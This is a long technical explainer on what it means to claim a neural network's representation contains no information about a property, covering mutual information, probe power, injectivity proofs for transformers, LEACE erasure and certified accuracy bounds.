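# Testing whether a neural representation contains no information about a property

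## What it means to say that a representation contains no information

A neural network converts each input into long lists of numbers, layer after layer, before it produces an output. To find out what information those numbers contain, researchers often train a second, much simpler model to predict some fact about the input from them. If the simpler model succeeds, they conclude that the numbers contain information about that fact. If it does no better than guessing, they often conclude that the numbers contain none. This second conclusion is an absence claim, and the same wording can mean several quite different things.

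### Representations, probes and bits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers for each token. The vector at a given layer and token position is a *representation* of the input, and its numbers are *activations*. A *property* is a label that a researcher tries to predict from the representation, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. To do this, the researcher trains a *probe*, a classifier that predicts the property from the activations, while keeping the network itself frozen. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) describes a network f, whose layer l maps an input x to the representation f_l(x), and a probe g, which maps f_l(x) to the property z. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, using learned weights, and adds a constant. For a yes/no property, it predicts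 yes when the total is above zero. Since a probe can memorise its training examples, researchers measure its held-out accuracy, which is the share of examples outside the training set that it classifies correctly.

Suppose a researcher tests a linear probe for a yes/no property on 2,000 held-out prompts, half with the property and half without, and the probe gets 1,020 right. Its accuracy is 51%, and blind guessing gives 50% on average. To decide whether the representation "contains no information" about the property, the researcher needs a measure of information.

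The standard one is *mutual information*, the reduction in uncertainty about the property that an unlimited observer gains from the representation. With Z for the property and R for the representation,

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R) = Σ p(z, r) · log₂ [ p(z, r) / ( p(z) · p(r) ) ].

H(Z) is the entropy of the property, which is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the network. It equals 1 bit for a yes/no property whose two answers are equally common. H(Z | R) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who sees the whole representation and knows exactly how it relates to the property. The sum runs over all combinations of property and representation. The table below shows the calculation for a toy representation with a single unit, either high or low, and a property that is yes half the time.

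| Unit and property | P(high, yes) and P(low, no), each | P(high, no) and P(low, yes), each | Accuracy of the best guess | Mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.250 | 0.250 | 50% | 0 |
| Barely related | 0.255 | 0.245 | 51% | 0.0003 |
| Weakly related | 0.300 | 0.200 | 60% | 0.029 |
| Strongly related | 0.450 | 0.050 | 90% | 0.531 |
| Identical | 0.500 | 0 | 100% | 1 |

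In the 60% row, for example, the two larger cells each contribute 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.25), the two smaller cells each contribute 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.25), and the four terms add up to 0.029.

A probe computes its predictions from R, so they can't contain more information about Z than R does. A true accuracy above chance therefore sets a minimum for the mutual information between R and Z. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calculates this minimum with Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to remaining uncertainty. With about 50 candidate answers, a probe accuracy of 0.739 gives a minimum of roughly 2.32 nats, or 3.3 bits. A low accuracy doesn't set a maximum, because a better probe might predict Z more accurately from the same activations.

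### Four claims in the same words

Taken literally, "no information" means I(Z; R) is zero. The activations then have exactly the same distribution for yes prompts as for no prompts, and no observer can beat chance, however much computing power it has.

A weaker claim is that a stated *decoder family* can extract no information about the property from the representation. A decoder family is the set of functions a probe can use, such as all linear classifiers, and the information it can extract is called usable information. Usable information can be zero even when mutual information is as high as possible. For example, two units might each be on for a random half of the prompts, independently of each other, with the property present when exactly one of them is on. The two units together determine the property, so the mutual information is one bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no property. But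 a logistic regression, a common linear probe, fits this data best by giving every prompt a probability of one half.

Other absence claims allow the representation to hold some information, but less than a *margin*, the smallest amount of above-chance decoding that would matter. Researchers have to fix the margin and state its unit before they see the data. If it is two percentage points of accuracy, the claim is that the probe's true accuracy lies below 52%. The unit matters because the same accuracy can correspond to very different amounts of mutual information. If the probe has a 51% chance of being right on every prompt, as in the table, the mutual information is 0.0003 bits. If the representation instead determines the answer for 2% of prompts and is uninformative about the rest, the best probe is still right 51% of the time, but the mutual information is 0.02 bits, about 70 times as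 much. All of that information concerns about 40 of the 2,000 prompts, which could be the ones that matter to a researcher worried about rare inputs.

Finally, a researcher may mean that the representation adds nothing to what the input, or an untrained network, already provides. This can be true even when a probe scores 80%. Belinkov describes several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from networks with random weights, and he takes them to show that a trained network's score should be compared with an untrained network's. By a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no representation carries more information about a property than the input the network computed it from. In terms of mutual information, then, no representation adds anything to the input, so saying this of a particular representation is informative only if the researcher restricts the inputs or the decoder.

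Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, restricts the inputs to define a "floor", the best prediction of the property from a declared set of simple inputs. The "ceiling" is the best prediction from the full input. He trained transformers to pool simulated studies and probed them for the studies' total precision. When he shifted the data, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40. Most of that loss was already in the data before the network processed it. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, and the probe recovered about the same share of the gap between them, 78% before the shift and 82% after it.

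### Why a chance-level score is not evidence of absence

A researcher with 1,020 correct answers out of 2,000 would normally begin with a significance test, which gives the probability that guessing would do at least this well. That probability, the p-value, is about 0.19 here. This is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the result is not significant.

The probe's result is compatible with a representation that holds no information about the property, or only a little. The 95% confidence interval, a range of true accuracies that fit the data, runs from 48.8% to 53.2%, and a probe whose true accuracy was 52% would fail to reach significance on 2,000 prompts about 45% of the time. The representation may also hold a great deal of information that the probe missed. The decoder family may not include the function that would read the property, the training set may have been too small, or the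 researcher may have picked the wrong layer or token.

A larger test set helps to separate "none" from "a little", at least for this probe. It does nothing about the weak instrument, and a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises, makes the reason plain. They consider a probe's cross-entropy, a score that penalises confident mistakes, and split it into three terms:

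cross-entropy = H(Z) − I(Z; R) + the probe's own error,

where the probe's own error is the distance between its stated probabilities and the correct ones. Say the score in the running example comes out at 1 bit, which is what constant guessing earns. H(Z) is also 1 bit, so the mutual information and the probe's error must be equal. Both may be zero. Both may just as well be 0.4 bits. More test prompts would pin down the total without saying anything about how it divides.

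Medical statisticians had met the statistical half of this problem long before. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), Altman and Bland considered misreading non-significant findings a far greater problem than neglecting the clinical importance of significant ones. Alderson (2004), in a paper with the same title, again warned that trials with "negative" results may have been too small to exclude important differences. A simulation reproduced by Dienes (2014) in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results* illustrates how little a high p-value shows on its own. It repeats one experiment many times, with a real effect and a 50% chance of detecting it. One run gave a p-value of 0.028 and the next gave 0.817, though the effect was the same. Dienes points out that to accept a null hypothesis from a confidence interval, a researcher must first specify a region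 of negligible effects, which for a probe means a margin. He prefers Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses. They can favour the null without a stated minimum effect, though the researcher still has to say roughly what size of effect the rival theory predicts. In neuroscience, where decoding from brain activity raises the same question, *Using Bayes factor hypothesis testing in neuroscience to establish evidence of absence* (2020) notes that p-values can establish that a manipulation has an effect but not that it has none.

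Researchers disagree about how much evidence a failed probe provides. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list "not encoded" as an inappropriate conclusion to draw from low probe accuracy. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result is weak evidence because it shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point of extraction. *Representation in large language models* (2025), by contrast, holds that the failure of all attempted probes is strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent.

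The disagreement seems to be mostly about what has been tried. A probe's failure is evidence that information is absent to the extent that the probe would have succeeded if the information were present. A non-significant result on 2,000 prompts has a probability of about 95% if the probe is purely guessing and about 45% if its true accuracy is 52%. The result is therefore only about twice as probable under guessing (a simple Bayes factor), which is weak evidence. If the true accuracy were 60%, a non-significant result would be almost impossible, so the same data nearly rule that out. These conclusions apply only to the accuracy of this probe. Ten more linear probes would tell us little about whether a nonlinear probe could read the property, because they would all miss the same things.

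### Why absence claims are worth making

A successful probe establishes little about how a network works, so there is limited value in avoiding these difficulties by reporting only what probes find. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties from a language model's representations and measured the effect on its behaviour. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), they concluded that probing performance does not correlate with a property's importance to the task.

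Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, found that a probe could read nesting depth from the activations of small transformers that match brackets, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. When they deleted the directions the probe relied on, the models matched brackets as well as before, but masking the attention link to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. They add that the attention step probably does use some of the depth geometry, so "not necessary" is safer than "unused". Their models also have only two layers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap between decodability and causal use in a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using a probe of true and false statements. Ablating features that mattered only to the probe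 flipped 6% of outputs, against up to 27% for features that the probe shared with the model.

The absence of information would support a firmer inference than its presence. Anything later layers compute from a vector alone is a function of that vector, so it cannot contain information that the vector lacks. If a representation has no information about a speaker's identity, neither later layers nor someone who steals the activations can recover the identity from it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) mentions speaker identity as a privacy concern, and a probe in that work recovered it from the speech model wav2vec2-base with 94.5% balanced accuracy.

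This reasoning requires zero mutual information. An upper limit on the mutual information, in bits, supports a weaker version, because later layers can extract no more than that limit. A margin on one probe's accuracy does not set such a limit. Showing that the representation adds no information beyond what an untrained network provides is also not enough, because later layers can use information whether or not training put it there. The claim about a decoder family is enough only if the family includes every function the rest of the network can compute, which the family of linear classifiers does not.

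Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, show that a weak linear probe can be misleading. They fine-tuned an image model to count objects, then copied the activations at one object's position in a two-object image into the run on a one-object image. At the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from one to two, and the reverse swap changed it from two to one. Linear probes at the same positions and layers recovered the count only poorly, so their low accuracy did not mean that the model could not be using this information. The result comes from one model, and its probes were weak there rather than at chance.

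Even zero mutual information at one site does not rule out information about the property elsewhere in the network. A transformer can store the property in another token's vector and retrieve it later through attention. Two sites can also jointly carry information that neither carries alone. If the two on/off units from the earlier example are at different token positions, each position has zero information about the property, but a later layer that reads both has access to all of it.

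### False absence and false presence

A claim that information is absent can be wrong because the probe was too simple, had too little training data, or was applied to the wrong layers or units. A claim that information is present can be wrong because the probe memorised labels for words that recur in the training and test sets, or learned something that is only correlated with the property. A researcher who tests many layers and units will also find some that look significant by chance.

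*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a brain scan of a dead fish appeared to show responses to photographs of people. It reports tests on a BERT language model with random weights. Using 300 film reviews, uncorrected tests found components of the model's activations that correlated with the reviews' sentiment, and a simple probe predicted sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations. But a random network's activations still depend on the words of the review, so they may well hold information about sentiment, which the probe could use. The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned to represent sentiment.

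Safeguards against false presence, such as correction for multiple tests, can make false absence more likely. With one test at the 5% level, the probe in the running example needs 1,038 correct answers for significance, and a probe with a true accuracy of 52% reaches that number about 55% of the time. If the researcher probes 12 layers and divides the threshold by 12, the probe needs 1,060 correct answers, and the chance of detection at any one layer drops to about 19%.

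The choice of probe involves the same trade-off. Belinkov reports that Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested probes on arbitrary labels and found that nonlinear probes often did well on these too. Linear probes had higher selectivity, meaning a wider gap between performance on the real task and on the arbitrary one. Pimentel and colleagues (2020) argued instead for the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of the information present. Hewitt and Liang were guarding against wrongly concluding that information is present, and a simple probe does reduce memorisation. But a simple probe is riskier for a researcher who wants to claim absence, since every function left out of the decoder family is one more way to miss the property. Such a researcher needs a positive control, a case where the information is known to be present, to check that the same probe, with the same amount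 of data, would have found it.

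## What can be proved about absent information

A positive control checks one probe at a time, whereas a mathematical proof could cover every possible probe. The main proofs count against the strictest absence claim, that the mutual information is zero, because they show that in many language models even a single vector preserves all the information in the prompt. Proofs of absence exist, but they require restrictions on the probe, the representation or how the property enters the prompt.

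### What a one-to-one representation keeps

Let X be the input and R = f(X) the representation that a network computes from it. By the data-processing inequality, for any function f,

I(Z; f(X)) ≤ I(Z; X).

If f is one-to-one, meaning that no two inputs share a representation, it loses nothing. An inverse f⁻¹ then recovers the input from the representation, and a second use of the inequality gives

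I(Z; X) ≥ I(Z; f(X)) ≥ I(Z; f⁻¹(f(X))) = I(Z; X),

so all these quantities are equal.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied this argument to BERT, which computes a vector for each word from the whole sentence. They assumed that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences or positions. Ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic, they considered such a match infinitely improbable because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. If so, BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. They called this statement cynical because it answers the probing question before anyone trains a probe.

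Their experiments also show roughly how much a good probe can miss. They trained 50 deep networks for each estimate and kept the best. For parts of speech in Turkish, the probe on BERT's vectors left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while a probe on fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context, left only 0.23. But if BERT's vectors are unique, each one determines the word and therefore its fastText vector, so BERT's vectors can't contain less information. Apart from sampling error, the BERT probe must have missed at least 0.13 bits. The BERT probe did worse than the fastText probe in six of the eleven languages, though only barely in Telugu.

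Uniqueness was an assumption in that work. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved it for decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Take two different prompts, s and s′, and let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token vectors when the model has parameters θ. The proof has three steps:

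1. The function h is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameters with no volume.
2. It isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the two prompts. If they first differ at an early token, for example, one can point an attention head at that token and copy its identity into the last vector. A random draw of the parameters therefore gives the two prompts the same vector with probability zero. Since a limited context window allows only finitely many prompts, this holds for all pairs at once.
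3. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of parameters, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, except from starting points that themselves have no volume. Training therefore doesn't move the model into a collision either.

The theorem requires smooth components (such as GELU or tanh activation functions), a finite vocabulary and context, random initialisation from a distribution with a density, and a finite number of gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Its conclusion fails if someone manually gives two tokens the same embedding. The proof doesn't cover rounded weights, activation functions with kinks, or models that aren't decoder-only, such as BERT.

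Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained language models. They compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. In Llama-3.1-8B the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer and 0.62 at the last. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Rounding the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions either. These are small samples of all possible prompts, so the proof remains the main evidence that different prompts produce different vectors.

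Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from activations with an algorithm called SIPIT. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until the model reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. But SIPIT needs the model and the vectors at every position of a layer. The vector at the last position is enough in principle, but they left an efficient method for that case to future work. Recovery also applies only to vectors that real prompts produce. As *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out, transformers aren't invertible in the strict sense, since their components can map different arbitrary inputs to the same output.

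If the last-token vector determines the prompt, it also determines any property that the prompt determines, such as whether the prompt contains a negation. The mutual information between the vector and the property is then as high as it can be. Suppose the researcher in the running example ran the 2,000 prompts through a model that meets the theorem's conditions and probed the last token. The representation would contain one full bit about the property even though the linear probe scored 51%. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude more generally that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing".

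The prompt may not determine the property. If the property is whether the user who wrote the prompt is left-handed, a one-to-one representation contains exactly as much information about it as the prompt does, which may be none. The theorem also assumes numbers of unlimited precision. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has at most 2^65,536 possible values, whereas a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 2^67,900 prompts of 4,000 tokens, so some of those prompts must share a vector. Nearly all of those prompts are gibberish, so the collisions do little to support a claim of absence for ordinary text. The theorem also holds at random initialisation, so an untrained network keeps the full bit, and the bit's presence is not evidence of learning.

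### Why a sample cannot certify zero

Where the theorem doesn't apply and the activations are continuous, no sample is large enough to establish zero mutual information without further assumptions.

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 labeled activation vectors, no two of them alike. In one case, someone labeled each vector by tossing a fair coin, so the labels are independent of the vectors and the mutual information is zero. In the other, someone tossed a fair coin in advance for every possible vector and recorded the results in a table, and each vector gets the label in its table entry. The vector then determines the label, so the mutual information is one bit. But because the researcher sees no table entry more than once, any particular sequence of 2,000 labels has the same probability in both cases, 1 in 2^2,000. Only a repeated vector could help to distinguish them, since its label would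 always be the same under the table but would change half the time under fresh tosses.

Any rule for detecting absence has this problem. Suppose a rule returns "no information" 95% of the time when the labels are fresh coin tosses. It must then also return "no information" 95% of the time on average across all possible tables. So for at least one table, it returns "no information" at least 95% of the time even though a full bit is present. If a rule wrongly returns "no information" at most 5% of the time for every table, it can return that result at most 5% of the time when the information really is absent.

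The table needn't be infinite. If it divides the activations into a billion equally probable cells, with one toss per cell, the chance that any two of the 2,000 vectors share a cell is about 0.2%. The first bit of a prompt's cryptographic hash is a real example of a similarly arbitrary function. It depends only on the prompt, so in a model covered by the injectivity theorem, the last-token vector determines this bit. However, no known practical probe would predict it with better than 50% accuracy on new prompts.

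A well-known theorem concerns the opposite task, certifying that a lot of information is present. Suppose a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and the bound is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever the distribution. McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that, with at least 96% probability, this bound is no larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 2,000 samples that is about 20 nats, or 29 bits. The reason is again a lack of repeats. N samples from a distribution with a vast number of rare values look the same as N samples from one with a small multiple of N² values, which has much lower entropy.

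This limit matters for showing that two images share hundreds of bits. It doesn't affect a yes/no property, which has at most one bit. To claim that information is absent, we need an upper bound on mutual information, but a probe gives only a lower bound. The coin-toss argument rules out any useful upper bound that holds for all distributions of continuous activations.

### Information that a limited observer can use

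Most researchers don't care whether an enormous table of coin tosses could read a property. They want to know whether a realistic observer could. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure this by restricting the observer to a decoder family V. A predictor f in V looks at a representation r and gives each answer z a probability, f[r](z). The uncertainty that remains for the best predictor in the family is

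H_V(Z | R) = inf over f in V of E[ −log₂ f[R](Z) ],

where E is the average over inputs and "inf" is the lowest value the family can reach or approach. H_V(Z | ∅) is the same quantity when the predictor sees no representation. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(R → Z) = H_V(Z | ∅) − H_V(Z | R).

The family V must include predictors that ignore the representation, which ensures that usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If the representation and the property are independent, usable information is zero for every family. But it can also be zero for a particular family when the two are dependent, as the earlier example of the two on/off units showed. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about any property that a network encodes in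 a highly nonlinear form.

Processing can increase usable information, so usable information doesn't obey the data-processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with any label as the plain text, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a language model that reads only plain text can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. Layers of a network can also make information usable. For example, a later layer may compute whether exactly one of the two on/off units is on, after which a linear probe can read the property perfectly.

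In return, usable information can have an upper bound from finite data. Suppose every predictor in V gives probabilities whose natural logarithms lie between −B and B. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the estimate from N examples differs from the true usable information by at most

4 · C + 2B · √( 2 ln(1/δ) / N ) nats.

C is the family's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise on N examples. It typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The bound limits both overestimates and underestimates, so a small estimate from a large sample can support the claim that there is little information the family can use.

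The sample has to be very large. Suppose a researcher wants 95% confidence and keeps the probe's probabilities between 10% and 90%, so that B is 2.3. With 2,000 examples, the second term alone is 0.40 bits. Reducing it to 0.01 bits takes about 3.3 million examples, and the bound still includes the complexity term. The bound covers the worst case for every predictor in the family, so typical errors are probably much smaller.

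Usable information still assumes that the observer knows the best predictor in the family, whereas a real probe has to learn one from limited data. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, build this into the definition. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a data set d of N examples. Its information about the property is

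I_θ(R → Z | d) = H_θ(Z | d) − H_θ(Z | R, d).

Each term is a cross-entropy, which is the agent's average surprise at the true answers given its beliefs after seeing d. The first term uses the agent's beliefs without the representation, and the second uses its beliefs with the representation. Processing can add information in this sense, because an agent may learn a pattern from a hundred BERT vectors that it would need far more raw sentences to learn.

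Bayesian information can also be negative. Pimentel and Cotterell consider two independent variables and an agent that wrongly expects them to match. With two equally common classes and no data, the agent gives probability 2/3 to a match and 1/3 to a mismatch, though each occurs half the time. Its average surprise is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or 1.085 bits, compared with 1 bit if it ignored the second variable. The Bayesian information is therefore −0.085 bits, although the mutual information is zero.

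Negative values also occur when the representation does contain information. In their experiments with very little data, the agent overfitted when given large representations such as BERT's, and did worse than if it had relied on label frequencies alone. With unlimited data and suitable priors, Bayesian information converges to mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the true distribution, and to the usable information of its decoder family if they don't. A score at or below zero may therefore mean only that the training set was small. A learning curve, which plots the probe's score against training-set size, gives some indication of whether this is the problem.

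### Cases in which absence is provable

The easiest way to guarantee that a representation contains no information about a property is to control the input. In a decoder-only model, the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. If a researcher chooses the last word of each prompt by a coin toss that is independent of the earlier words, then by the data-processing inequality all the earlier vectors have exactly zero mutual information with the toss. This result holds for every probe and can be proved without examining any activations. It doesn't carry over to ordinary text, where the earlier words help to predict the later ones.

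Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that a linear probe can do no better than a constant predictor if and only if every class has the same mean activation vector. For a yes/no property, the average vector over yes prompts must equal the average over no prompts. An equivalent condition is that every component of the activation vector has zero covariance with the property.

If the class means are equal, no linear predictor can beat the best constant prediction under a loss that is convex in the prediction, such as cross-entropy or squared error. For such a loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor is its prediction at the class mean. When the means are equal, the predictor therefore can't do better than a constant that always gives its prediction at the shared mean. The converse holds for cross-entropy.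 If a constant is the best linear predictor, a small change in any weight can't reduce the loss, and this is possible only if the class means are equal.

The theorem requires that the activations have a finite mean and that each class have nonzero probability. The class means must be taken over the whole population of inputs. Sample means almost never match exactly, and even when they do, the population means may differ.

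The theorem doesn't cover accuracy, because the share of wrong answers isn't a convex loss. Suppose a representation has one unit, which is +1 on 90% of yes prompts and −9 on the rest, and −1 on 90% of no prompts and +9 on the rest. Its mean is zero on both kinds of prompt, so with enough data logistic regression gives it no weight. But a rule that answers yes whenever the unit is positive is right 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes the same limitation for AUROC, the probability that a random yes prompt scores higher than a random no prompt. The unit's AUROC here is 81%.

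Belrose and colleagues use the theorem to edit activations. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the class means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible in terms of mean squared distance:

edited r = r − W⁺ P W (r − E[R]).

W rescales the activations so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P picks out the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a yes/no property, this removes at most one direction from a vector that may have thousands of dimensions, and nonlinear probes can often still recover the property. On new prompts, the class means are only approximately equal because the researcher estimates them from a sample.

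If a representation has only a few values, one can put an upper bound on the accuracy of every classifier, linear or not. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, wanted to guarantee that nobody could use a data set's representations to discriminate by age or sex. They used a decision tree to sort people into k cells and gave everyone in a cell the same representation. The best possible classifier can then only guess the more common group in each cell, after adjusting for the size of the groups. To bound its accuracy, one counts the groups in each cell on held-out data, calculates a confidence limit for each proportion, and averages these limits over the cells, allowing also for uncertainty about the cells' sizes.

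The result is a 95% upper bound on the balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two groups) of any classifier. It needs no assumption about the distribution, but the encoder must be fixed in advance, and the held-out examples must be independent draws from the population to which the claim applies. In one test on health records, the certificate limited the gap between two age groups' rates of positive predictions to 39.1 percentage points, so no classifier could predict the age group with a balanced accuracy above about 70%. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 further classifiers on the same representations, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and all stayed below the limit. On some other tasks the certificate was as low as 12 points, or a balanced accuracy of 56%, but the intended predictions were less accurate.

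The number of examples per cell determines how strong the claim can be. Suppose a representation has ten values and 2,000 prompts are split evenly among them, so that each cell has 100 yes prompts and 100 no prompts. The upper bound on accuracy is still about 60%, because each cell's true proportion is uncertain. With 200,000 prompts and the same even split, the bound drops to about 51%. If each prompt had its own cell, the bound would be useless.

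Ordinary activations are close to that last case. A researcher could group them into ten clusters and certify the cluster labels, but the certificate would cover only the labels. By the data-processing inequality, the original vectors may contain more information than the labels.

### From accuracy to bits

Once a bound covers every classifier, it also limits the mutual information. Suppose a property is yes half the time. For each representation r, let p(r) be the probability that the answer is yes. The best classifier guesses the likelier answer, so its accuracy a is the average of the larger of p(r) and 1 − p(r). The mutual information is the average of 1 − h(p(r)), where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a yes/no answer with probability p. For a given a, this average depends on how the advantage over guessing is spread across inputs, but it always satisfies

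1 − h(a) ≤ I(Z; R) ≤ 2a − 1.

As in the earlier comparison at 51% accuracy, the lower limit (Fano's inequality for two classes) is reached when every prompt gives the same advantage, and the upper limit is reached when some prompts reveal the answer and the rest give no information about it.

| Best possible accuracy | Least mutual information, bits | Most mutual information, bits |
|---|---|---|
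| 51% | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| 53% | 0.003 | 0.06 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.80 |

A best possible accuracy of 53% is therefore compatible with about 0.003 to 0.06 bits of information. At the upper end, the representation determines the answer for 6% of prompts and gives no information about the answer for the other 94%. Guessing gets half of those right, so the total accuracy is 6% + 47% = 53%.

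In the running example, the 95% confidence interval describes the accuracy of only one linear probe. Its upper end, 53.2%, would limit the mutual information to 0.064 bits only if no other classifier could exceed that accuracy. If the prompt determines the property and the last-token vector determines the prompt, the best possible accuracy is 100%.

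## Significance tests and equivalence tests on probe accuracy

Bounds that hold for every classifier require special conditions, such as a representation with only a few possible values. Most researchers who claim that a representation contains no information about a property have only a single trained probe and its score on held-out prompts. From this they can establish at most that the probe's true accuracy is close to chance, and the significance test they usually run isn't enough to establish it.

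### The test against chance and its power

The significance test on the running example gave a p-value of 0.19, because 1,020 correct answers is only 0.9 standard deviations above what a guessing probe averages. (Many researchers shuffle the labels to find out how a guessing probe would score, instead of relying on a formula.)

The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. With 2,000 prompts, the power is about 22% if the probe's true accuracy is 51%, 55% if it is 52%, and 84% if it is 53%. For 80% power, a researcher needs about 3,900 prompts at a true accuracy of 52% and about 15,500 at 51%, because halving the effect quadruples the required sample size.

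A very large sample causes the opposite problem by making trivial effects significant. Masharipov, Knyazeva and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Evidence for the Null Hypothesis in Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, describe a brain-imaging study that averaged 100 runs of data from a single subject, about eight hours of scanning. Activity in over 95% of the brain differed between a simple visual stimulus and rest. If a researcher calls every non-significant region inactive, the number of inactive regions depends largely on scanning time.

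These calculations concern the test set, but the training set matters too, because a probe trained on too few examples may have a low true accuracy. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method for choosing the amount of data when comparing two probing set-ups, such as the same probe on two networks. The researcher runs a small pilot, enters half the difference between the two scores into a theoretical bound on how far a trained probe can fall short of the best one in its family, and solves for the number of training examples. In the paper's case studies, data sets of the recommended size always gave a power above 80%.

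For a logistic regression on vectors of 4,096 numbers, Zhu and colleagues calculate that about 40,000 examples are enough to keep the shortfall under five percentage points. However, they seem to miscount the possible probes as 2^32 × 4,097, when 4,097 weights with 2^32 possible values each allow (2^32)^4,097 combinations. With that count, the same bound requires about 73 million examples. It is therefore better to treat the method as a rule of thumb that worked in their experiments than as a guarantee.

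Calculating sample size from a pilot difference also doesn't work for a study meant to show absence, because the required sample grows without limit as that difference approaches zero. For pilots with nearly equal scores, Zhu and colleagues suggest drawing repeated subsamples and treating the set-ups as equivalent if their results are almost indistinguishable. Without an equivalence margin, this again means accepting a null hypothesis because no significant difference was found.

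### What is lost by counting right answers

Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however far the probe's output is from the threshold, so it discards some of the information in the outputs. Suppose a linear probe's weighted totals for yes prompts and for no prompts follow two bell curves of equal width, just far enough apart for an accuracy of 52%. With 2,000 prompts, a t-test on the difference between the two average totals detects the effect about 72% of the time, compared with 55% for the test on accuracy. The accuracy test needs 57% more prompts to match the t-test. AUROC, which uses the ranking of the totals, is nearly as sensitive as the t-test when the curves are bell-shaped.

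A researcher can also skip the probe and test whether the average activation vector differs between the classes. The classical method is Hotelling's T² test, which measures the distance between the two averages relative to the noise in each direction. *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues, 2016) compared such tests with tests on classifier accuracy. In most of its simulations, which used 40 examples with 23 measurements each, the best tests of averages detected differences more often than the accuracy tests did.

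They then compared the two approaches on brain scans of about 200 people, each of whom heard 20 human vocal sounds and 20 other sounds. With the same control on false discoveries, a test of averages found 1,232 places that distinguished the two kinds of sound, and a test on the accuracy of a linear classifier found 441, including 399 of the same ones. Anyone who took a non-significant classifier result as evidence that a place held no information about the kind of sound would probably have been wrong about most of the 833 places that only the test of averages found.

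Part of the disadvantage comes from the small samples. With 40 examples, accuracy can take only about 40 values, so the test is often stricter than its 5% limit on false alarms requires. This hardly matters with 2,000 prompts. Splitting the data into training and test sets also leaves fewer examples for each. In addition, the simulations favoured tests of averages because the classes differed mainly in their averages.

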